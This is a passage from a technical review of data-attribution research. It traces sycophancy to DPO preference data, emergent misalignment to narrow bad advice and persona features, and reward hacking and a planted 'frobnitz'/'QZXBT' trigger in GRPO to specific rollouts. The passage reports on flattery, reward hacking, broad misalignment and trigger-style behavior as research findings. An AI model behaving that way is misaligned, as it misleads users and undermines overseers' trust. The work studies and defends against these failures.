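| Qwen 3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen 3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

Across the combinations, the log-ratio explains 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters more than the chosen answers alone, as the Llama row shows. Llama 3.1 8B gives in more than three times as often as Qwen 3 32B, but using its answers as the chosen ones barely changed the student when another sycophantic model wrote the rejected ones.

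However, the fit depends heavily on one model. Recalculating it from the published rates without the six combinations that involve Qwen 3 0.6B lowers the explained share from 77% to about 18%. The writers' sizes could also explain the results. The sign of the log-ratio correctly predicts whether the student's rate rises or falls in 14 of the 16 cases, but so does the rule that it rises when the larger model writes the chosen answers. The log-ratio fails for the two Qwen combinations with 4B and 14B, and the size rule fails for the two OLMo 2 combinations. The experiment clearly shows that the choice of writers matters, but less clearly that their sycophancy is the reason.

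When the student was trained with the original Qwen roles reversed, its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because a fifth of its answers contained no readable choice. It also still agreed with the user 81.7% of the time when the user named a specific wrong option, so it isn't simply a more honest model either.

A second model family gives cleaner evidence about how the models that write the answers affect sycophancy. The official DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B lowered the rate of giving in to plain objections from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu's prompts but had Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B write the answers, DPO raised that rate to 27.0%. In the same run, the rate of giving in to a named wrong option fell from 71.4% to 59.7%, so the new answers did not make the model more sycophantic in general.

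### Other training objectives

To find out whether this is specific to DPO, Blank and colleagues trained the same SFT checkpoint with six other objectives that contrast good and bad answers. Among other differences, KTO uses answers individually labeled good or bad, while ORPO and SimPO need no reference model. The researchers also tried plain SFT on the chosen answers.

| Objective | Sycophancy rate | Second answers with no readable choice |
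|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen answers | 21.3% | 0% |
| DPO (official checkpoint) | 31.6% | 6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 11% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 14% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 49% |

All six reach at least DPO's rate, which suggests that the contrast itself transfers the behavior. The figures for IPO and especially APO-Down are unreliable because they leave out so many unreadable answers. SFT on the chosen answers produced a little under half of DPO's increase, so imitating a writer can transfer some sycophancy even without rejected answers.

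### Two filters that failed

Blank and colleagues next tried to remove the responsible pairs with Goodfire's probe method, which had greatly reduced harmful compliance in OLMo 2. They built the behavior vector from answers given under pushback. Removing up to 60,000 top-ranked pairs, nearly a quarter of the data, did not reduce sycophancy.

Goodfire computed all activations with the SFT model, whereas Blank and colleagues used the DPO model for the new answers. Their vector therefore also includes any general difference between the two models' activations, which may have weakened their version.

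The second method, logit-linear selection, does not use activations. It asks how much an instruction $s$ to behave in the target way would change the probability of each answer:

$$\Delta(x,y) = \log\pi(y \mid x,s) - \log\pi(y \mid x), \qquad w = \frac{\Delta(x,y_c)-\Delta(x,y_r)}{\ell_c+\ell_r}$$

Here $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. A pair gets a high weight $w$ if the instruction favors its chosen answer over its rejected one. The researchers tried 12 instructions and kept one about yielding to social pressure. With it, the SFT model changed its answer 38.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Telling the model to be extremely sycophantic had almost no effect.

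With OLMo 3's training settings, a student trained on the 25,000 top-weighted Qwen pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. More aggressive settings produced a difference of less than 3%, and removing the top-weighted pairs did not help. The same method worked on Tülu 2.5, an older collection of preference data.

### Diffuse causes

The results suggest that the cause is spread so thinly over the data that no small set of pairs accounts for the behavior. If all 260,000 pairs contributed equally, removing any 60,000 would leave 77% of the total effect, however well the pairs were ranked. Changing the writers alters every pair, which would explain why it has a large effect when filtering has none.

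Training on random samples of the Qwen pairs gave sycophancy rates of 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000. The last rate is about the same as the official DPO model's, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the full dataset and still get a model that is about as sycophantic.

This curve alone doesn't prove that the cause is diffuse. If a hidden group of pairs were especially harmful, a random 60% of the Qwen pairs would contain about 60% of that group, and the rate would rise with sample size in much the same way. The evidence for a diffuse cause is the curve together with the failure of two different rankings and the large effect of changing the writers. A better attribution method might still find pairs that matter more than others. MAGIC, which replays training backward, would be a stronger test, but nobody appears to have tried it on this data.

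### What human labels reward

In much of OLMo 3's preference data, labels reflect which model wrote an answer. Human labels could promote sycophancy more directly, if people prefer to hear that they are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured this in three datasets:

- HH-RLHF, the source of Min and colleagues' pairs
- Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote between two models' answers
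- Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries choose among four answers

They kept conversations in which the user makes a claim, and had a language model judge both the claim's validity and how far each answer agrees with it. The agreement gap is

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{preferred answer agrees more}) - P(\text{preferred answer agrees less})$$

The last two rows of the table instead compare how often the preferred answers and the other answers wrongly agree with the user or wrongly challenge them. All figures are in percentage points.

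| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable claims about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

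People prefer agreement somewhat more often than not, but much of that agreement is appropriate. Preferred and rejected answers differ by at most 2.3 points in how often they agree inappropriately, and preferred answers are also less likely to challenge a user who is right. The main exception is Chatbot Arena, where people strongly prefer agreement with invalid moral claims, such as a user's mistaken account of a conflict. Averaging over that dataset or searching all three datasets together would hide this group of examples.

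Grading by two other language models also gave a positive overall gap in every dataset. But their grades for individual answers often differed from the original grader's, so small differences between groups of claims are uncertain.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no models on these human labels. They suggest that rewarding justified agreement could still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general, but an audit of labels cannot test that. Labels may not predict the effect of training. Those in OLMo 3's preference data usually penalize agreement with false claims, but DPO on that data still made the model yield more.

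### A cause need not be the origin

Yang and colleagues found that SFT models already score at least 92% as high on sycophancy as their preference-trained successors. This is compatible with preference data having a large effect, because the amount of sycophancy present before DPO doesn't determine how much the final behavior would change if DPO used different data.

Both answers depend on the kind of pressure. Blank and colleagues also tried challenges that name a specific wrong option.

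| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | Challenge without an alternative | Challenge naming a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Final | 33.0% | 94.5% |

DPO cannot add much to a rate of 97.5%. The rebuttals that Yang and colleagues used for factual questions always include a wrong answer, so this result supports the earlier explanation of the small rise they found during DPO. It also fits Yao and colleagues' finding that when an objection includes an alternative answer, most post-trained models give up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

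For challenges without an alternative, the effect of DPO depends on its data. Blank and colleagues trained students from the same SFT checkpoint, changing only who wrote the answers, and the students' rates ranged from 0.2% to 38.1%. A stage comparison measures the effect of the data the developers used, so it can miss how much different data would have changed the result.

Preference training also helps determine which questions a model gives in to the user on, as Huang and Cai showed for OLMo 3. When they repeated their prediction test for Tülu 3 8B, predicting from the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a model that other developers had post-trained from the same base removed only 19%. So a developer can't safely reuse a list of vulnerable questions from a related model.

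Preference-trained models wrote much of the SFT data, so Yang and colleagues did a preliminary check of whether that data passes on the models' sycophancy. They scored the Stanford Human Preferences data along their sycophancy direction, and it scored below both the SFT and the preference data in all three model families. This result doesn't support the idea, but the score measures resemblance, so it can't rule out an indirect effect.

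### Pair, dataset or writer

Tracing individual pairs is appropriate when a pair's label conflicts with its text, as in the errors Min and colleagues planted. An influence function can then shortlist labels for people to review. If removing the top-ranked pairs works no better than removing random ones, a longer list is unlikely to help. The next step is then to compare larger parts of the data. For OLMo 3, training separately on the Qwen and GPT-judged parts revealed more than either ranking of individual pairs. For human labels, the parts to compare might be groups of claims with the same validity, or datasets collected under different instructions.

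When models wrote the training answers and the cause of sycophancy is spread across many examples, it is probably best to trace the cause by which model wrote each answer. Dropping all pairs from a few writer models also produced the largest fall in harmful compliance in OLMo 2, although that removed far more data. Researchers can measure each writer model's behavior without any training, then repeat DPO on the same prompts with answers from different models. This requires a record of which model wrote each answer, which Tülu 3's data lacks.

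Blank and colleagues recommend choosing writers with similar levels of sycophancy. That may not be enough, because Qwen 3 14B and 4B have similar rates (5.3% and 6.7%) and the student's rate still reached 24.5% when the 14B model wrote the chosen answers. When OLMo 2 32B wrote the chosen answers and OLMo 2 7B wrote the rejected ones, the student's rate stayed at 11.9%, and its accuracy on the knowledge test matched that of the official DPO model. Developers would still need to check that such a replacement preserves the other improvements they wanted from preference training.

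## Tracing broad misbehavior to narrow bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the insecure code as material for a security course. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behavior outside the subject of the training data that is caused by fine-tuning and not explained by a loss of ability.

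The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the test. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48. A single rate can also combine several behaviors. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could differ in which behaviors had worsened, such as deception or sycophancy.

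Emergent misalignment is hard to trace because the training examples that cause it do not resemble the behavior they produce. For example, a text search of the training data for answers that recommend violence would not find the insecure code that led the model to give such answers.

### Some bad advice matters more

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether all harmful examples contribute equally to broad misbehavior. The researchers used three datasets of wrong advice, on cars, careers and education, with 5,900 training examples each. They fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B in most experiments, and ten Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in some. Each fine-tuned model answered 44 general questions ten times. Qwen 3 32B graded the answers for alignment from 0 to 9, and those below 3 counted as misaligned. All the models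 became more misaligned.

To get a target with a gradient, Paulo and colleagues compared each answer's grade with the average for the same question. With $a_{q,k}$ for the grade of answer $k$ to question $q$, and the sign chosen so that a higher $f$ means more misalignment, the target's gradient is

$$\nabla f = \sum_{q}\sum_{k}\,(\bar a_q - a_{q,k})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{q,k}\mid x_q)$$

If three answers to a question have grades of 8, 8 and 2, the average is 6 and the weights are −2, −2 and +4. Features that all three answers share, such as being in English, mostly cancel out.

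They scored the training examples at the final checkpoint with EK-FAC and with gradient cosine similarity, removed a fifth of the data and retrained. As a baseline, they ranked the examples by how strongly the WildGuard classifier labeled them harmful. Each filter had 12 runs, one for each combination of four initializations and three data orders. If runs varied by 3 points, as in the earlier example of a retraining check, the difference between two filters would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. The table gives approximate results for career advice.

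| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

Gradient similarity worked almost as well as EK-FAC. Ranking examples by loss or length worked much worse. Repeating some of the remaining data to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference.

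Removing the most influential examples has a small effect because the remaining examples are enough to misalign the model. Even training on a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset. Depending on which 5% the researchers chose, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%. When they repeated the data to keep the number of updates constant, the most influential 1% (59 examples) produced most of the full effect, while the least influential 1% barely raised the rate.

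The cause is therefore spread unevenly over the whole dataset. To check the middle of the ranking, Paulo and colleagues divided the data into tenths by influence and trained a model on each one alone. Misalignment generally rose with influence, from about 20 points below the rate for a random tenth to about 20 points above it. Kowal and colleagues also found that examples in the same category of bad data differ in how much they misalign a model.

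The difference may be partly due to how strongly each example trains the model to give the bad advice itself. Models trained on only the least influential fifth of the examples gave misaligned answers in the training domain just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

The most influential answers also seem more malicious than the least influential ones. One of the most influential tells a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer to avoid courses and spend six months watching home renovation shows. One of the least influential recommends a free beginners' course to a software engineer who asked for advanced training, which is unhelpful but hardly malicious. Influence correlated moderately with how wrong and how overconfident a judge model rated the advice. But choosing training data by those ratings changed misalignment less than choosing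 it by influence, and Paulo and colleagues say they cannot convincingly explain what makes an example influential.

### Recognizing bad advice and measuring its effect

Every example in these datasets is bad, so a harmfulness classifier has little to separate. Paulo and colleagues therefore also trained on a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. But when the researchers removed the top fifth of each method's ranking, the models trained on the EK-FAC-filtered data were slightly less misaligned than those trained on the WildGuard-filtered data.

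This is possible because the AUC measures only whether bad examples rank above good ones, not how the bad examples rank against each other. Suppose a developer can remove two examples from a mixture of ten. Five are good and have no effect on the misalignment rate, and five are bad and add 6, 5, 1, 1 and 1 points to it.

| Ranking | AUC | Examples removed | Fall in misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
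| All bad examples first, the mild ones at the top | 1.00 | Two mild bad ones | 2 points |
| The worst example first, then a good one, then the other bad ones | 0.84 | The worst one and a good one | 6 points |

Removing a fifth of the data from the real mixture can delete at most 40% of the bad examples, so it matters which ones are removed. Of the examples selected from the ends of EK-FAC's ranking, 96% had the expected label.

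The amount of data removed may also explain why a judge model did so much better than EK-FAC in Rosser and Lee's planted-data test. They removed enough data to delete every bad example, so a method only had to recognize the bad data. A classifier is probably the better choice when developers can delete a whole category. Attribution is more useful when they can remove only part of it, or when the harmful examples do not look harmful.

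### Features that exist before fine-tuning

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that the original model already represents harmful characters, and that bad advice makes it more likely to act like one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such representations in four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and separately on harmless answers from the same field. They then used sparse autoencoders to compare average feature activations on 44 test prompts:

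$$\Delta_i = \bar a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_i^{\text{harmless}}$$

Subtracting the activations of the harmless version removes changes that come from learning about medicine or law in general. The features that rose included ones for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation. Features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant fell.

Steering tests whether a feature can cause the behavior. Vetter and colleagues selected 126 features across the four models and added each one to the activations of a model trained on harmless answers. Twenty-five made the model misaligned. The strongest, a jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features that had also shifted during fine-tuning almost never had this effect.

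Subtracting a feature from a misaligned model tests whether its misbehavior depends on that feature. Subtracting one feature associated with grandiose, villainous declarations lowered the misalignment rate of Gemma 2 9B after medical fine-tuning from 27.5% to 0.4%. But subtracting some features that strongly induced misalignment did little to reduce it. The size of a feature's shift during fine-tuning also didn't predict how well it could induce misalignment.

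Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, intervened during training instead. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen 2.5 14B process identical answers after telling it that the speaker was either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in its activations to find a small set of directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. However, the model failed to learn the narrow bad advice too, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes that advice lead to broad misbehavior. The experiment also covers only one model.

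OLMo 3 7B, the main model in the bad-advice experiments, also has a direction for "evil" from very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the direction's steering effect stopped growing after about 12 billion tokens, and that a similar direction developed early in another model, Apertus 8B.

### Web documents that activate the features

Vetter and colleagues then looked for pretraining text that might have produced the features. The four models' pretraining data is not public, so they searched a million web pages from OLMo 3's training mix instead. They ranked the pages by how strongly each activated a feature. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control and sarcastic opinion pieces.

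This part of the study retrieves text that resembles a feature, but does not show that the models trained on those pages or learned the feature from them. A causal test would need new pretraining runs with and without such text.

The researchers tested whether fine-tuning on the retrieved content causes misalignment. For three of the features, they paired pages with suitable user prompts and removed web clutter while keeping the original text. They also had GPT-4o mini write new prompts and answers inspired by the same pages. The table shows the highest misalignment rates with 1,000 pairs, using the pages retrieved for each model's own feature, and the share of incoherent answers in those runs. The random pages are a control.

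| Training data | Gemma 2 9B: misaligned | Gemma 2 9B: incoherent | Gemma 3 27B: misaligned | Gemma 3 27B: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved pages, cleaned up | 2.3% | 73% | 4.6% | 32% |
| New answers inspired by retrieved pages | 7.1% | 7% | 10.4% | 10% |
| New answers inspired by random pages | 3.8% | 9% | 4.0% | 9% |

Unlike the human-written pages, the synthetic answers produced coherent misalignment. The retrieved content also matters, because answers inspired by random pages had a smaller effect. These results come from eight questions and one training run per setting, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

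The synthetic data could have worked because of its question-and-answer format or its language-model wording. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. The models became broadly misaligned, which is evidence that synthetic text isn't necessary. The lowest-rated answers had a larger effect, but even the highest-rated ones caused some misalignment. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken earlier safety training, in addition to any lesson the model draws from bad advice.

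### Prompts near the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that the misbehavior spreads mainly to prompts that the original model already represents similarly to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and later "evil" scores averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to produce worse answers. This probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from the best layer. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from earlier activations and explained 20–50% of the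 variation.

The form of the training data affected these results. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same roughly halved misalignment on average. Directions for misalignment also differed between datasets. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of about zero. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

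These findings are evidence against the explanation that any bad data activates a single "evil persona". They are compatible with a weaker version, in which a model has several harmful tendencies and different data strengthens different ones.

### Why scores may not carry over

The gradient itself depends on a model's existing representations. For one token and one linear layer, an example's gradient is the product of the layer's input activation $a$ and the gradient $\delta$ at its output. The dot product between a training example $z$ and a target answer $q$ is therefore

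$$\langle \delta_z a_z^\top,\; \delta_q a_q^\top\rangle = (a_z\cdot a_q)\,(\delta_z\cdot\delta_q)$$

The first factor measures how similarly the model represents the two inputs, and the second measures how similar the desired changes are. If the activations' dot product is 0.6 in one model and 0.1 in another, and the second factor is the same in both, the same training example scores six times as high in the first model. A curvature correction would also differ between the models.

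Paulo and colleagues found this kind of disagreement. When they retrained the same model with another seed, the new influence scores had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 with the old ones. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's training data with other models' scores usually helped, but OLMo's own scores worked better. The same was true for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Scores from the same model family did not transfer noticeably better than those from other families.

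Scores can also change between checkpoints of one model. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of a model's harmful answers to general questions. The table gives the probability that an insecure example scores higher than a secure one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model used to compute gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with the other model's harmful answers |
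|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |

For Mistral, the connection between insecure code and harmful answers appears only after fine-tuning, so a developer who screened the data with the original model would have missed it. For Qwen, using the other model's answers reversed the ranking. This test measures only recognition, because Reddy and colleagues did not retrain without the top-ranked code.

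Nadaf's measurements also suggest caution about scores computed before training. In his model, the first update on ordinary chat data pointed more strongly toward misaligned answers than the first update on insecure code. The comparison was informative only when he kept the code the same and changed its framing in the prompt.

For broader effects, scores from one model can work well for others. Reddy and colleagues used the 600-million-parameter Qwen 3 to score all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3's SFT data by their similarity to unsafe answers. They removed the top 20% and trained three other small models on the rest. The success rate of an automated jailbreak fell from 48% to 37% for Qwen 3 1.7B, from 38% to 30% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 48% to 41% for OLMo 2 1B. Filtering with a judge model had little effect. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a general weakening of safety is a more direct signal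 than the link between code and unrelated harmful answers, and so depends less on the particular model.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* by Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) also supports using small models as substitutes. They trained language models of different sizes on ten data mixtures and compared the losses. Results from models with 57 million parameters generally predicted which mixtures would work well for models with 760 million, although the smallest models did poorly on two question-answering tests. All of these models were trained from scratch with similar recipes. The effect of a particular example may differ more between models that have already been through different post-training.

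The other examples in the training set also matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes training a model on examples that pair a distinctive system prompt with reward hacking, in which a model games its task. Training on these examples alone left the model's misalignment rate roughly unchanged at 7%. When the researchers added clean examples without that prompt, so that only 20% of the data was bad, the rate under the distinctive prompt rose to 16%. The contrast between the two kinds of examples apparently taught the model to associate the bad behavior with the prompt. Here, removing the clean examples would reduce the misalignment, although neither a classifier nor a human reviewer would find anything wrong with them.

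## Tracing through reward models and reinforcement learning

DPO trains a model directly on preference pairs. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the pairs affect the model only indirectly. Developers first train a reward model $R$, which learns to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one:

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big)$$

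The language model then generates rollouts, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. The updated model generates the next rollouts. Removing one preference pair therefore changes both the rewards and the rollouts that the model later trains on. An attribution score computed on the recorded run does not account for the change in rollouts.

Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests and trains for three rounds of ten rollouts each. Each complying rollout raises the compliance rate by 10 percentage points times its reward, and refusals have no effect. With a reward of 1 for complying, the rounds contain one, two and four complying rollouts on average, and the rate rises to 20%, 40% and 80%. Suppose also that removing one group of preference pairs would halve the reward.

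| Change | Final rate predicted from the recorded rollouts | Actual final rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Remove the group of preference pairs | 45% | 34% |
| Delete the complying rollout from round 1 | 70% | 40% |

Deleting the first complying rollout directly causes a 10-point drop. But the model then generates only one complying rollout in the second round and two in the third, so the actual drop is four times as large.

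### Separate scores for SFT, reward models and DPO

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, adapted influence functions to each stage of RLHF. They trained three Pythia models and Llama 7B on about 100,000 examples from HH-RLHF, first with SFT and then with either DPO or PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm). Afterward, the models agreed with stereotypes more than twice as often, mostly because of SFT. They also leaked private information more often, mainly because of DPO or PPO.

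To trace such changes, Li and colleagues used a fast approximation of the influence function with a different loss for each stage: the language-modeling loss for SFT, the reward model's loss for PPO and the DPO loss for DPO. They measured each training example's influence on a set of answers from before and after the stage. They then divided each example's score by the largest score in the dataset and averaged the results, so a positive average means the data tended to push the model in the direction of the observed change.

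For Llama 7B, the average for stereotypes was 0.115 in SFT, 0.044 in PPO and 0.027 in DPO. For privacy, the corresponding averages were 0.042, 0.060 and 0.074. Both patterns match the measured changes in behavior. However, one extreme example can shrink a stage's average, so the sizes of the averages are hard to compare across stages. The researchers checked the scores against benchmark trends and their own judgment of selected examples, but did not retrain the models with any data removed.

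The PPO scores also estimate only how a pair affects the reward model's preference between old and new answers, not what the language model would have learned without that pair. Min and colleagues' search for mislabeled pairs has the same limitation, since it ended at the reward model.

Correcting the reward model may not be enough to correct the language model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers listed the ways a language model had exploited its reward model and retrained the reward model on data targeting those exploits. In a new run, the language model still exploited the reward model, mostly in different ways. So even if a trace correctly identifies the pairs behind one exploit, removing them might only lead the model to another.

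### Attribution within one round

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem of changing data by looking at one round of PPO at a time. The rollouts for a round are fixed before its updates begin, so the researchers can apply TracIn within the round. One of their targets is the log-probability of a particular action. The other is a proxy for total reward:

$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat A(x,y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

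Here $\hat A$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better an answer did than expected.

In a simple navigation game, many of the most harmful training records had an advantage with the wrong sign, so a bad move counted as a good one. In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues traced how a car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, the most influential records were those that rewarded slowing down or penalized another action, whatever the traffic situation. Later they came mostly from similar traffic situations, and near the end of training most influence scores were close to zero.

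Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to produce less toxic text. Dropping the rollouts with negative scores, about half of the data, cut the total running time to roughly a quarter of the original. They acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. The scores also can't connect a behavior in the final model to rollouts from much earlier rounds.

### Following an effect into later rollouts

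Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the effect of a training sample by removing it from one update and letting the altered model write its own later rollouts. Their estimate extends unrolling. Let $d_t$ be the change in the parameters at step $t$, and $d_{\text{start}}$ the change at the start of the current round, when the model wrote that round's rollouts. For later rounds,

$$d_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\,d_t - \eta_t S_t\, d_{\text{start}}, \qquad S_t = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla L(z,\theta_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{start}}(z)^\top$$

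where $b$ is the number of samples in the batch and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model that wrote the rollouts. The first term is ordinary unrolling. The second accounts for the altered model writing some answers more often and others less often. One cannot differentiate a sampled answer, but one can differentiate its probability, which is what $S_t$ uses.

In a simulated moon-landing task, some samples that looked harmful within their own round helped over several rounds. Liu and colleagues tested the estimates by retraining two simulated robots for two rounds without subsets of the data, using new rollouts. The correlations between predicted and actual effects were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Leaving the term for new rollouts out of the estimates changed their correlations by at most 0.001.

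The changed rollouts mattered much less in this test than in the invented example above. But the test had only two rounds, so a removed sample could affect only one later set of rollouts. The researchers also argue theoretically that the second term stays small, but they assume a learning rate that falls from round to round, and they say the term could dominate in other settings. One likely case seems to be a rare behavior that reinforcement learning rewards whenever it appears, because each success produces more examples to reward.

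### Filtering rollouts by influence

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) uses attribution to improve reasoning. Its method, I-PPO, takes the dot product of each rollout's gradient and the gradient on a validation set of good solutions. It drops rollouts with a negative dot product and gives more weight to those with a larger positive one.

In tests on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, I-PPO did significantly better in 36 of 45 comparisons. For example, Llama 3 8B answered 68.3% of questions correctly on a school mathematics test when trained with I-PPO, compared with 55.7% when trained with PPO. In the smallest model, dropping a random half of the rollouts worked worse than using the scores. However, the error estimates come from running each trained model five times and do not include variation between training runs. I-PPO also learns from the validation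 solutions, which ordinary PPO does not use.

In the smallest model, most rollouts had positive scores in the first 100 training steps, but negative ones outnumbered them after step 200. Shu and colleagues also found that, among rollouts that reached the right answer to a mathematics problem, 23–30% of those with negative scores skipped essential steps, compared with 11–19% of those with positive scores, depending on the model. The method therefore removes some poor reasoning, but most of the correct answers it drops do not skip essential steps.

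Shu and colleagues chose PPO partly because removing a single rollout is harder to interpret in GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO compares the reward $r_i$ of each rollout with those of the other rollouts to the same prompt:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four rollouts have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Without the first rollout, the other three have equal rewards and no longer affect the update. Deleting one rollout thus changes the effect of the others before the model generates any new ones.

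Gradient size can also distort a filter's selections. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) drop training examples whose gradients oppose their batch's average gradient. But each example is part of that average. If three examples have gradients of 0.5 and a fourth has −3, the average is −0.375, so the filter keeps the fourth and drops the others. Jia and colleagues call this self-protection, and offer a version that compares each example only with the rest of the batch.

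### BehaviorTrace: a planted trigger

The filtering results show that influence scores can improve training, but not that they can find the rollouts behind a particular behavior. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether they can, using BehaviorTrace, an open set of tools for evaluating attribution in reinforcement learning.

The experiment trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". A short SFT stage on ten examples introduced the association. GRPO then ran for 1,000 steps, with four prompts per step and four rollouts per prompt. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". An attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus. In three runs with different seeds, the models showed the behavior on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20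 test prompts.

In an earlier, similar setup with the bonus available throughout training, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining lowered the rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect. This is good evidence that the bonus strengthened the behavior, although the SFT stage had already introduced it. Nautiyal did not repeat the removal test in the main setup.

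The first attribution test used one gradient for each training step. If N rollouts received the bonus, the table shows what share of the N top-ranked rollouts had received it.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine similarity | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| TRAK-style score | 39.9% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
| TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Gradient size only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
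| Random | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| Best possible with one gradient per step | 58.2% | 57.2% | 55.1% |

Ranking steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the behavior, outperforms all three attribution methods on two of the three seeds, even though all three methods score more than four times chance.

This happens because GRPO's advantage formula gives no gradient to a group of rollouts with identical rewards, while a bonus for only some of them creates differences and therefore a larger update. Gradient size shows which steps had a training signal, but not what the model learned from them. Among the early steps that did produce an update, every method was within about 3 percentage points of chance. No method could have done much better, because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient.

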